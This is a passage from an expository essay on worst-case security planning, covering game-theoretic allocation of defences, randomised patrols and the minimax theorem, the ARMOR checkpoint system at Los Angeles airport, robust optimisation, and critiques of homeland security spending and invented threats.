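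For larger problems, Brown and colleagues use a computer to propose a defence, find the worst attack against it, and then look for a defence that does well against all the attacks found so far. It then repeats the last two steps. In the small example, the first proposal is to do nothing, which allows damage of 10. The second allows 5 and the third 3.5. After the third round, a separate lower bound on the damage is also 3.5, which proves that no defence can do better.

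Bier, Cox and Azaiez favor models in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, because they avoid some of the harder parts of game theory. A fuller model might need to describe what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker. They accept the criticism that game theory can assume unrealistically clever opponents, but this matters less for a worst-case guarantee. An attacker who fails to find the worst target does less damage than the guarantee allows, so the guarantee still holds if the attacker is less clever than assumed.

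The defender does need accurate damage figures. Suppose depot B is worth 40, but the defender believes it is worth 30 and divides the budget as before. An attack on B would then cause damage of 35 instead of the expected 25, while the correct figure would have led to a split with a worst case of 30. Brown and colleagues write that if analysts cannot estimate the damage for each pairing of a defence with an attack, "we have no business doing risk analysis".

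### When the targets are parts of one system

Unlike a depot, which is valuable on its own, a pump or a power line matters because of the system it belongs to. A series system fails when any part fails, and a parallel system fails only when every part does. In *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, Bier and Abhichandani (2003) used game theory to study how to defend both kinds. According to *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken, 2007), Bier and Abhichandani took the probability of an attack as given and had the defender minimise the attack's chance of success, which depends on how much the defender spends on each part.

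With that aim, the two kinds of system can need opposite defences. For example, a town might have an old pump that an attack would destroy with probability 0.8 and a new pump that an attack would destroy with probability 0.5. The defender can reduce these probabilities by a total of 0.3.

If the town needs both pumps, an attacker with one attack will choose the old one. The defender should spend the whole budget on protecting that pump, which lowers its probability of failure to 0.5. This again equalises the two pumps, but by probability of failure instead of damage.

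If either pump can supply the town alone, the attacker has to destroy both. If the two attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 before the defender spends anything. Strengthening the old pump lowers it to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and strengthening the new one lowers it to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The defender should therefore protect the pump that is already stronger. Equalising the two probabilities, as strengthening the old pump does, is the worst way to spend the full amount here, because two probabilities with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

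The advice for parallel systems depends on how protection works. If each unit of protection cut a pump's failure probability by the same percentage, instead of the same amount, the choice of pump would matter only if one were cheaper to protect, and the defender should then choose that one.

Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, find a similar contrast with a different model. Their defender tries to make an attack as expensive as possible without changing its chance of success. The attacker tries the parts one at a time, keeping the expected cost as low as possible, until the system fails or can no longer be brought down.

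Suppose it costs 10 to attack either pump. If the town needs both pumps, the attacker starts with the old one and attacks the new one only if the first attack fails, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. Starting with the new pump would cost 15. The defender should first raise the cost of attacking the old pump to 16, where the expected cost is 18 in either order. After that, the defender should raise both costs together, in proportion to the pumps' chances of failing under attack.

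If one pump is enough for the town, the attacker starts with the new pump, because it must be destroyed anyway and, if that attack fails, paying for another is pointless. The defender should therefore protect the new pump first. Azaiez and Bier prove that the same procedure works for systems that combine series and parallel parts, as long as each part appears only once in the diagram and protection is equally cost-effective everywhere. In each group of parts, the defender raises the cost of attacking the attacker's first choice until it is no better a target than the next.

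Azaiez and Bier admit that the attacker's expense is only a stand-in for what the defender cares about. Using it makes some sense when nobody knows how much the attacker can afford, but it could lead a defender to keep spending long after an attack had become too expensive for anyone. It also poorly suits computer attacks, which may cost almost nothing to launch.

### Defences that protect more than one target

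In the depot problem, a lock at A does not protect B. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) starts with independent sites like these, then adds border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. Suppose the defender spends 10 of the 40 units on intelligence that stops an attack with probability q. The other 30 units bring the depots down to (30, 30, 10), so the expected damage from the worst attack is 30 × (1 − q), which is below 25 if q is more than 1/6. Shared protection becomes more attractive as more targets tie for worst, because the defender would otherwise have to protect each one separately.

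Several kinds of protection also make it harder to plan in stages. With only one kind, a bigger budget never requires the defender to take protection away from a site, so a defender who receives money every year can keep adding to what is there. Golany and colleagues show in the 2012 paper that with two kinds, a bigger budget can require taking protection away from a site. In their example, attacks on two sites would do damage of 2 and 1. The defender begins with one unit of a resource, say guards, that reduces the damage by 1 at the first site or 0.6 at the second. The unit is best used at the first site, which leaves the damage at 1 at both sites.

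Two units of another resource, say cameras, then arrive. Each removes 0.8 at the first site but only 0.2 at the second. The defender should put both cameras at the first site and move the guard to the second, which leaves 0.4 at each. If the guard cannot move, the best the defender can do is 0.68. A defender who expects the cameras may therefore want to keep the guard movable, even if protection is somewhat weaker until they arrive.

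Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, study a series system, which falls if any one of several types of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, succeeds. The defender divides each of several resources among the attack types, and a resource may work against more than one type. The attacker has a separate budget for each type. Both sides may randomize their allocations, as long as these match their budgets on average, and neither sees what the other has allocated.

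When there are two types of attack, the upper and lower limits on the defender's chance of survival are provably equal, and the resulting formula can be used to measure the value of flexible defences. Suppose the attacker has budgets of 1 for the first type and 3 for the second, and the defender has 4 units. If 2 units work only against the first type and 2 only against the second, the system survives with probability 0.25. If all 4 work equally well against both, the defender should direct about 37 per cent of them at the first type, and the probability rises only to 0.27. But if the defender had bought 3 units that work only against the first type and 1 that works only against the second, the probability would be 0.15. So flexible defences are worth most to a defender who has to buy them before knowing how strong each type of attack will be.

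## Randomising when the attacker cannot see the draw

With only one guard, a defender who protects A every night can lose 30 at B. Drawing lots to decide where to post the guard lowers the loss to 20 on average, as long as the attacker does not learn the result of the draw.

Suppose the defender rolls a die every evening and sends the guard to A on a roll of 1 to 4 and to B on a 5 or 6. An attacker who goes to A finds it open one time in three, so the average loss is 60 × 1/3 = 20. An attacker who goes to B finds it open two times in three, and the average loss is 30 × 2/3 = 20. C never has a guard, but an attack there costs only 10. Here is the die next to two other plans, with the average loss from each attack:

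| Plan | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Guard each depot one night in three | 40 | 20 | 6.7 | 40 |
| Guard A two nights in three, B one night in three | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The probabilities matter as much as keeping the draw secret. A defender who guards each of the three depots with equal probability leaves A open on average two nights out of three, and does worse than one who keeps the guard at A every night.

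### Finding the best odds

Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of guarding each depot. The defender wants the smallest number v that satisfies these conditions:

- 60(1 − p_A) ≤ v
- 30(1 − p_B) ≤ v
- 10(1 − p_C) ≤ v
- p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, with none of the three negative

This is a linear program, with the same form for any table of losses L(a, s). For every state s, the sum of p(a) × L(a, s) over all options a must be at most v. The attacker may randomise too, but that requires no further conditions. As von Stengel (2022) points out in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the expected loss from a mixed attack is a weighted average of the expected losses from the separate attacks, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

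With three depots, the defender can find the answer by hand by equalising losses as for the budget, but dividing the guard's nights instead of money. To hold the average loss down to v, the defender must guard A with probability 1 − v/60 and B with probability 1 − v/30. At v = 30 these probabilities add up to only 1/2, which leaves the guard free on half the nights. The defender can keep lowering v until they add up to 1, which happens at v = 20, with probability 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B.

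C needs protection only if v falls below 10, which takes 5/6 of a guard at A and 2/3 at B, or one and a half guards in total. If a defender with one guard protected C one night in ten, the average loss at A and B would rise from 20 to 22 at best, with no benefit because the attacker already prefers A or B to C. A defender with two guards should give C a share. The best plan leaves A open one night in nine, B two nights in nine and C six nights in nine, so the average loss is 6.7 wherever the attack falls. Keeping the two guards at A and B every night would allow a loss of 10 at C.

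Randomising helps more when the top two depots are closer in value. Suppose they are worth a and b, with a the larger, and C is worth less than ab/(a + b). The worst-case expected loss is b with a fixed guard and ab/(a + b) with the best draw. The difference is b²/(a + b), which is 10 for the values of 60 and 30. If both depots were worth 60, drawing lots would halve the expected loss, from 60 to 30.

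### The attacker's side and the minimax theorem

The attacker has a matching problem, which is to choose probabilities that make the average loss as large as possible wherever the guard turns out to be. The answer is to attack A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The average loss is then:

- 2/3 × 30 = 20 if the guard is at A
- 1/3 × 60 = 20 if the guard is at B
- 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 30 = 40 if the guard is at C

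So the attacker can guarantee a loss of at least 20, and the defender can hold it to at most 20 by rolling the die. Neither side can therefore do better by changing its plan alone. The attacker gains nothing by attacking C either, because against the die that causes a loss of 10 instead of 20.

The attacker goes to B twice as often as to A because A is worth twice as much, and at that ratio the defender gains nothing by keeping the guard permanently at either depot. If the attacker went to A more than one time in three, the defender could leave the guard there permanently and lose less than 20 on average. A record of twice as many attacks on B would therefore be no reason to keep the guard at B for good.

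The two answers of 20 agree because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers every zero-sum game in which each side has a finite number of options. In any such game there is a number v, the value of the game, with two properties. The defender has a mixed strategy that keeps the average loss at or below v whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one that keeps it at or above v whatever the defender does. In symbols, if p and q are the two sides' probabilities and E(p, q) is the average loss, then

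min over p of max over q of E(p, q) = max over q of min over p of E(p, q) = v.

The minimax theorem is easy to prove with linear programming. The defender's and attacker's programs are duals of each other, and Brown and colleagues used the same kind of dual to simplify their three-stage model. Both programs have solutions, so the duality theorem implies that their optimal values are equal. Von Stengel recounts that when George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Von Neumann guessed that the duality theorem and the minimax theorem were equivalent. It is easy to derive the minimax theorem from the duality theorem, but Dantzig's 1951 proof of the converse had a gap, which von Stengel's paper fills.

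Von Neumann later wrote that without the minimax theorem "there could be no theory of games", according to *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019). Because of the theorem, the defender can choose the best odds without guessing which strategy the attacker will use, and a computer can find those odds efficiently. Other games often lack these practical advantages. Brandl and Brandt think it is premature to conclude, as is usual, that rationality alone requires a player to use those odds.

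### What the attacker may know

As with the two bombers, the defender could publish the odds, because the average damage is the same for A and B.

An attacker who learns the result of each roll goes to B on the two nights in three when the guard is at A, and to A on the other nights. The average loss is then 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 60 = 40, which is worse than the loss of 30 when the guard always stays at A. If the attacker learns the result only with probability k, the average loss is 20 + 20k, so rolling the die is better than a fixed guard as long as k is below one half.

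An attacker can also predict the draw if it follows a pattern. A guard who follows the rota A, A, B, A, A, B spends the right share of nights at each depot, but anyone who watches for a week can predict the next posting, and the average loss is again 40. The guard therefore has to roll again each night. Randomising also works only if the attacker has to commit to a target before seeing where the guard is. If the attacker can look through the fence at A and then drive on to B, the draw is no longer hidden, and the guard should always be at A.

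The loss of 20 is an average over rolls of the die. When both sides play their best strategies, the defender loses nothing in four attacks out of nine, 30 in another four and 60 in the remaining one. Minimising the average is therefore right only if a loss of 60 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 30, an assumption already made in using expected utility.

Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015) show in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that the attacker's attitude to risk makes no difference in a zero-sum game. Against the die, an attack on A gains 60 one time in three, and an attack on B gains 30 two times in three. A cautious attacker might prefer B and a gambler might prefer A, but the defender loses 20 on average in both cases.

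In other games, the attacker's attitude to risk can matter a great deal. In an example by Qian and colleagues, the defender has one guard for two targets. The attacker gains 1 from the first target or 2 from the second if it is open, and loses 1 if it is guarded. Guarding the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6 makes them equally attractive on average. The standard model assumes that the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour by choosing the second target. But a cautious attacker chooses the first, because an attack there is more likely to succeed. If the defender gains 1 by stopping an attack and loses 100 when the first target falls, the average result is 0.4 − 60, or a loss of 59.6. Always guarding the first target would have limited the loss to 1, the amount the defender loses when the second target falls.

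*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, for a large class of games that are not zero-sum, the best odds to announce are also a best reply to an attacker who has not seen them. The proof assumes that a patrol able to cover some set of targets could also cover any part of that set. The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once.

### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

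In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose, by a weighted random draw, which roads into the airport would have checkpoints. From that November it also assigned dog patrols to the eight terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues, who built it, write in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009) that the police had asked for random schedules. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved through the sites in a fixed order, much like the rota at the depots.

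ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The police choose a combination of roads, and the attacker chooses one road or stays away. The payoffs depend on the damage the attacker could do from that road, the attacker's abilities, and the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker the police catch may still gain from the publicity. For a simple case with three sites and two checkpoints, where sites A and B matter far more than C, Pita and colleagues suggest that the program might choose A and B together 70 per cent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 per cent.

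This is also not strictly a maximin rule, because it relies on a forecast of who the attacker is. The police may face a well-financed terrorist or an amateur, and the program needs a probability for each type. It assumes that each type will make its own best reply to the odds, then averages over the types.

Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, for example when they have a tip about a particular road. The program warns them if they rule out a combination it would often choose or insist on one it would hardly ever choose, because frequent overrides would change the odds. It also had to leave some decisions to the officers, who disliked an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail and preferred a looser schedule.

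The most thorough evaluation is *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Two of its four authors had also worked on the paper describing the design. The team collected four kinds of evidence.

In the mathematical model, three dog teams with ARMOR's odds gave the police a better expected result than six teams that visited all terminals equally often. Equal visits are the same mistake as guarding each depot one night in three. But the comparison uses the payoffs and attacker behaviour that the program assumed when it chose its odds, so those odds were almost certain to do better. Tests of how much the inputs matter were more informative. When the researchers quadrupled the police's loss from every successful attack, the best odds stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. Taylor and colleagues still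 warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

They also report laboratory experiments in which people tried to steal gold guarded by pirates and were paid according to how well they did. Some players saw exactly how often each place had a guard, and others saw little or nothing. ARMOR's probabilities protected the gold better than equal probabilities in every condition, often by a lot. This is better evidence because the players were free to behave differently from what the model assumes, although they were not terrorists and had far less at stake.

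The third kind of evidence is what the checkpoints found. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms, and one car held 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive, and even that may be generous. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and there is no public figure for the years before. The police had also received more money, were running several checkpoints at once, and had begun to move them during the day. Any of these changes could have produced more finds without better odds. Someone driving into an airport with a pistol may also not have been planning an attack or studying the checkpoints.

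Finally, the head of the airport police thought the system "makes travelers safer", and a team of Israeli transport security specialists considered it a key part of the airport's defences. Officers could have overridden the schedules but chose not to.

This is good evidence that sensible odds beat equal odds or a fixed rota against people who are trying to win, but it doesn't measure deterrence, which may be the main benefit. Measuring deterrence would require counting the attacks that people decided not to make. Taylor and colleagues say that switching the system on and off to compare the results would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. The airport's arrest statistics were too sensitive to share with researchers, and a realistic mock attack could get somebody shot. Taylor and colleagues also count an attacker who gives up on the airport and goes elsewhere as a success, even though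 the damage may only have moved, as it did to the neighbour's warehouse.

Other agencies use similar systems to schedule US air marshals and Coast Guard patrol boats. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) list both examples in *Multidefender Security Games* and note that these models all have a single defender. If each depot had its own owner, every owner would want to be slightly better protected than the neighbours, so that the attacker would attack a neighbour instead. In the simpler models that Lou and colleagues study, this contest can be stable only if every owner guards everything all the time, which is generally far more protection than the owners would choose together.

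### When a draw helps without an opponent

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, asked whether choosing at random can reduce risk for a decision-maker who faces no strategic opponent. The answer depends on whether the probabilities are known, how the decision-maker measures risk, and whether the options can be blended.

If the probabilities are known and the aim is the lowest expected loss, a draw cannot help. Under the river forecast, the expected losses from guarding A, B and C are 18, 15 and 27. Any draw among the three gives a weighted average of these numbers, which cannot be less than 15. Delage and colleagues prove the same for every risk measure that never rates a lottery between two options as safer than both.

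Some common measures do not have this property. In one example, a manager must pick one of five projects using a measure that rewards a high average return but penalises results below the average. The safest single project has a risk score of 0.05. Projects 1 and 5 both score 0.15, yet choosing between them at random, with odds of 63 to 37, lowers the score to −0.054. Delage and colleagues say they would not argue with people who see this as a reason to give up the measure.

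A fixed choice is also good enough when the decision-maker can blend the options freely and a blend's measured risk is never higher than the average of its parts' risks. This is why hiding the budget split did not help the defender. For any random way of dividing the money among the depots, the average of the splits is also a possible split, and it does at least as well against every attack. The die helps in the guard example because a guard cannot be divided between A and B. If the defender could post two-thirds of a guard at A and one-third at B, and each fraction stopped that share of the damage, the loss would be 20 for certain without the die.

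In the remaining case, the probabilities are unknown and the decision-maker judges each choice by the worst probabilities that could be true. For example, an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. If the player names red, all the balls might be red, so the worst case is a certain loss of $1. Naming blue is no better. But if the player tosses a coin to decide which colour to name, the chance of a match is one half whatever is in the urn, and the average result is zero. With ten colours and a ten-sided die, the player would win 80 cents on average, while naming any fixed colour would still risk a certain loss of $1.

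Delage and colleagues prove that for every risk measure that is averse to this kind of uncertainty and meets a mild technical condition, there is some problem in which a random draw beats every fixed choice. They do not prove that it helps in every problem. The case for randomising also relies on the contents of the urn not depending on the coin. If somebody could swap the balls after seeing how the coin landed, the player would be as badly off as a defender whose die roll had leaked.

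### Defending an unlucky draw

Suppose the die shows a 5, the guard goes to B, and that night the attacker burns down A. The defender loses 60, twice the maximum loss with a permanent guard at A. Few officials would want to tell an inquiry that they had left the most valuable depot unguarded because of a die roll.

The inquiry should compare the policy of rolling the die with the policy of always guarding A. It will probably ask instead what would have happened that night if the guard had been at A. But the defender could not have known to put the guard there, and an attacker who knew that the guard never left A would have gone to B. Over 90 attacks by an opponent who plays as well as possible, always guarding A would lose 30 each time, or 2,700 in total. Rolling the die would lose about 1,800, including losses of 60 in each of around ten attacks, and the inquiry is looking at one of those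 ten. If there is only ever one attack, nobody will see the average, but the odds that the defender accepted beforehand were just as good.

This reply is more convincing if the defender can prove that they followed the die. The odds don't need to be secret, so the defender can publish them in advance, and an outsider can roll the die and keep a sealed record. Delage and colleagues suggest similar measures, including contracts with penalties, for decision-makers who may be tempted to ignore a draw once they have seen it. A commander who rolls a 5 can always find a reason to roll again. If that happens every time, the guard never leaves A, and the loss goes back to 30 as soon as the attacker notices. Drawing lots has also long been used to keep bias and interference out of public decisions, and ancient Athens often chose its officials this way.

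Still, averages justify randomising only if the numbers in the table include everything the defender cares about. If losing A in this way would also cost the defender the public's trust, the loss of A should count for more than 60. At 90, the best plan guards A three nights in four, and the average loss is 22.5. At 870, it guards A 29 nights in 30 and saves an average of only 1 compared with always guarding A, which is probably too little to justify having to explain the use of a die. A defender who could not accept a loss of 60, however unlikely, should leave the guard at A and accept a loss of 30.

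## Deciding which scenarios the worst case includes

The split of (35, 5, 0) is right only if the attacker can reach A and will hit just one depot. Both are assumptions about the scenario set, the states among which the defender looks for the worst case. Maximin ignores how likely these states are, so including or excluding a single state can determine the choice.

Suppose depot A stands inside an army base and the defender is sure that no attacker can get in. The defender leaves A off the list of possible attacks, and a budget of 40, split (0, 30, 10), fully protects B and C. Then an officer points out a weak stretch of fence and puts the odds of an attacker getting through at one in a million. If the defender adds an attack on A to the list, maximin moves 35 units to A, just as it would if the odds were one in two. An attacker who cannot get through the fence can then do 25 units of damage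 at B.

Minimising expected loss shifts resources to A more gradually than maximin does. Let r be the probability that the attacker can reach A, and suppose the attacker always does as much damage as possible. The defender then minimises r times the worst damage at any depot plus (1 − r) times the worst damage at B or C. The best split gives A nothing while r is below 1/3, 20 units while r is between 1/3 and 1/2, and 35 units only when r is above 1/2. Maximin gives A 35 units as soon as r is above zero. The economist John Harsanyi and later critics have found it absurd to give unlikely events so much weight. Harsanyi's example was a traveller who turns down a good job for fear of a plane crash. Adding a state can also leave maximin unable to choose between options, if that state brings the same huge loss whatever the defender does.

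Leaving out states is also risky. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that decision theory does not explain how to decide which states are possible. If the list of possible states is too short, some sensible options look dominated. For example, once a defender rules out an attack on A, any spending there looks dominated. If the list is too long, some useless options are not eliminated.

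*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) quotes the security analyst Bruce Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". For example, a nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant the country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. The complaint is fair about people who imagine a disaster for the option they dislike and none for the other. Maximin requires the worst case of every option, so it would compare the meltdown with the collapse. But whoever lists the scenarios can still decide the result by leaving out one of the two.

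### How many depots can fail at once

If the attacker can hit several depots, the worst case is the sum of the largest remaining damages. With a budget of 40, the results are:

| Depots hit | Worst case without protection | Best guarantee | Splits that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 25 | Only (35, 5, 0) |
| Two | 90 | 50 | Nothing at C, up to 20 at B and the rest at A |
| Three | 100 | 60 | Any split that wastes nothing |

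The depots are worth 100 together, so 60 units of possible damage remain after the defender spends the 40. An attacker with two hits does all of it except the damage at the least exposed depot. C is worth only 10, so the attacker misses at most 10 and the worst case is at least 50. The defender holds it to 50 by spending nothing at C and leaving at least 10 at both A and B. With three hits, the attacker does all 60 however the defender divides the money, so even the split (0, 30, 10), which leaves A unprotected, is as good as any other.

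So planning for more hits leaves more splits tied under the rule. A defender who plans for two might choose (20, 20, 0), which meets the guarantee of 50 but lets a single hit do 40 units of damage instead of 25. It is better to break the tie using the smaller number of hits. The split (35, 5, 0) is among the best in every row, so here the defender does not have to decide how many hits to expect.

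This always works when a unit of money removes the same damage everywhere, because any change to the equalised split raises the damage at a depot that was already among the worst. It can fail when protection works better in some places than in others. Suppose again that locks are half as effective at A. To plan for one hit, the defender should spend the whole budget at A, which leaves a worst case of 40, but two hits would then do 70 in damage. Moving 20 units of the budget to B lowers the worst case for two hits to 60 but raises it for one hit to 50, so this defender has to decide how many hits to plan for.

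### Limits on how much can go wrong

Operators of power grids usually plan to keep the system running after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. This is called the N−1 rule. It covers the worst single failure but assumes that only one element fails. One reason for this limit is the number of cases to check. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single failures, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

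Another reason is that pairs of failures should be rare. If each of the 1,000 elements independently has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, exactly one fails in about 1 per cent of hours, and two or more fail in about 0.005 per cent. But failures on a grid are often connected. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal. According to the final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, it resulted from many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generators disconnecting. A list of single failures is a poor way to prepare for such a blackout, or for a saboteur with two bombs, who would look for the pair of lines whose loss does the most harm.

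Computer scientists set a different kind of limit for systems in which some machines may send false messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of the generals are traitors. With oral messages, which a traitor can misreport, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Agreement therefore requires at least four generals if one is a traitor, and at least seven if two are.

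Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals are too few to agree on a plan when one may be a traitor. A commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the second reports having heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave different orders, and the first cannot tell which. If the commander is loyal, the first lieutenant has to obey and attack. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant has to retreat by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. A third lieutenant solves the problem, because all three can compare the orders they received and follow the majority.

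The guarantee holds for up to three traitors among ten machines, whichever machines they are and whatever false messages they send, but not for four. The designer therefore has to judge how many machines an attacker could take over. The number of machines can mislead if they all run the same software, because one flaw might let an attacker take over all ten.

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim have the planner assume that no more than a chosen number of quantities will take their worst values, and guard against the most harmful set of that size. The number can range from zero, where the planner trusts every estimate, to the total, where the planner prepares for every quantity to take its worst value at once.

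They tested this on a packing problem with 200 items to choose from, a weight limit of 4,000 and weights that could each be wrong by up to 10 per cent. Here is what caution cost:

| Protection | Value packed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,592 | 0 |
| Against about 37 weights at their worst | 5,506 | 1.5 per cent |
| Against all 200 weights at their worst | 5,283 | 5.5 per cent |

The middle plan has at most a 0.57 per cent chance of exceeding the weight limit. It is nearly as safe as planning for the full worst case, but gives up less than a third as much value. The risk is low because errors tend to cancel, with some items turning out lighter than expected while others are heavier.

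The 0.57 per cent probability holds only if the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. A supplier who secretly made every item 10 per cent too heavy would push the load far over the limit. The probability does not apply against an opponent, so the number of errors to plan for should be based on what the opponent can tamper with.

### The charge of overspending

Worst-case planners may also buy too much protection. Suppose the depots' budget is no longer fixed, and each unit of protection costs the defender the equivalent of 0.2 units of damage. Every unit up to 100 lowers the worst-case damage by at least a third of a unit, so a maximin defender buys all 100, at a cost of 20. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, a defender who buys nothing loses only 6 on average. Adding "no attack" to the list of states would not change the maximin choice, because it is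 never the worst case.

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, make this charge against American spending on homeland security. They estimate that by 2009 it had risen by $75 billion a year since the attacks of 11 September 2001. They calculate how many attacks would have had to succeed each year without the new measures to justify the increase. This number is the annual cost divided by the product of the loss from one attack and the fraction of the risk that the new measures remove. They assume that the new measures remove 45 per cent of the risk, which they consider generous, on top of the 50 per cent removed by older measures and public vigilance.

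| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion, a high estimate for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, as on 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb at Grand Central in New York | One in 30 years |

The 45 per cent is an assumption, but changing it would make little difference for the smaller attacks. In a later paper, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) show that even measures that removed all of the risk would have to stop 150 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston Marathon bombing to justify their cost, assuming losses of $500 million per attack. They count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths in total.

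The last row is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks that terrorists would otherwise set off a nuclear bomb in New York every 30 years can justify the whole sum. Mueller and Stewart reply that such a person should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, while most of the actual spending was aimed at much smaller attacks. This is a good reply, and it is consistent with maximin. A planner who followed the rule would buy whatever made the worst outcome less bad, and security guards at minor buildings do nothing to prevent a nuclear bombing, so officials who cite the worst case to raise a budget and then spend it on something else are not applying maximin.

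They also describe a scoring method that the Department of Homeland Security often used. A target received up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, plus up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that scored 80 and 0 would therefore outrank one that scored 55 and 20, even though nobody was expected to attack the first. Multiplying the two scores would have given the first target a zero.

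Mueller and Stewart reject the obvious objection that attacks were rare because the defences worked. They argue that a determined terrorist could always have found an unguarded target, and that there were few plots even in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. They may underrate deterrence, but it would have to have prevented an enormous number of attacks to explain why there were so few.

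They do not reject every measure. Stronger cockpit doors appear to pass their test. The FBI's counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion would pass if it removed 90 per cent of the risk and an attack like that of September 2001 would otherwise happen every 60 years. They think air marshals and body scanners, which together cost nearly as much, reduce the risk only negligibly.

Their argument is mainly about how much to spend and does not settle how to divide the money. A defender can often estimate roughly how likely an attack is from the historical record, even when the attacker chooses the target in response to the defences. A government could therefore set its budget by weighing costs and benefits, and still divide that budget to equalise the remaining damage across targets.

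### Invented threats

An opponent who knows that the defender plans for the worst case can try to make the defender add a scenario to the list. In the example of the depot in the army base, suppose the fence is sound and the defender has protected B and C completely, so an attacker can do no damage. The attacker then spreads a rumour that the fence has a hole. If the defender believes that an attack on A is even barely possible, the defender follows maximin and shifts the money to (35, 5, 0), and the attacker does 25 units of damage at B. The lie cannot raise the loss above the new guarantee of 25, but without it the loss would have been zero.

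*Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, an essay from Designing Decisions, describes how an enemy might exploit a country's worst-case thinking. In November 2001, after hearing that Pakistani nuclear scientists might have met Osama bin Laden, the American vice president, Dick Cheney, said the government should treat even a 1 percent chance that terrorists were getting a weapon of mass destruction as a certainty. This became known as the one percent doctrine. An enemy who knows about it can provoke a response without having a weapon. Planting a document or staging a meeting takes few resources, and the defender may respond with surveillance or even an invasion.

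Bin Laden boasted of something similar. In ABC News' *Full Transcript of Bin Laden Video*, from 2004, he says he need only send two fighters to the far east to raise a cloth marked "al Qaeda", and American generals will "race there", causing great human and economic losses. He had every reason to exaggerate, but the threat from al-Qaeda was real, since it had already killed thousands of people. His boast is evidence that an opponent had thought of the tactic, but it is weak evidence of how well the tactic worked.

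An attacker can also fool a defender who uses probabilities, but only while enough of the alarms are real. Suppose responding to an alarm costs 5 and prevents a loss of 60 if the alarm is real. On average, responding is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a one in twelve chance of being real. If an attacker sends 20 false alarms for each real one, responding to all 21 costs 105 to prevent a loss of 60, so the defender should stop responding. A maximin defender keeps responding as long as each alarm might be real.

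The defender can limit invented threats by asking for evidence that would be hard to fake before adding a state to the list. A rumour about the fence is easy to start, but the defender can send someone to look at the fence. When the defender can't check a threat, as with a secret weapons programme, they may have no good way to keep out invented threats without sometimes ignoring a real one.

### Whether a bounded set brings probability back

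All of these limits seem to depend on judgements of likelihood. The grid operator leaves out pairs of failures because they are rare, and Cheney's doctrine covers a threat with a 1 per cent chance but presumably not one with a tenth of that. Bertsimas (2011) contrasts robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that plans for the worst within a set, with stochastic optimisation, which assumes that the uncertainty has a probabilistic description. But the packing example used probabilities to show that 37 weights were enough. A critic can reasonably ask why someone who knows the odds well enough to bound the set does not use them for the whole decision.

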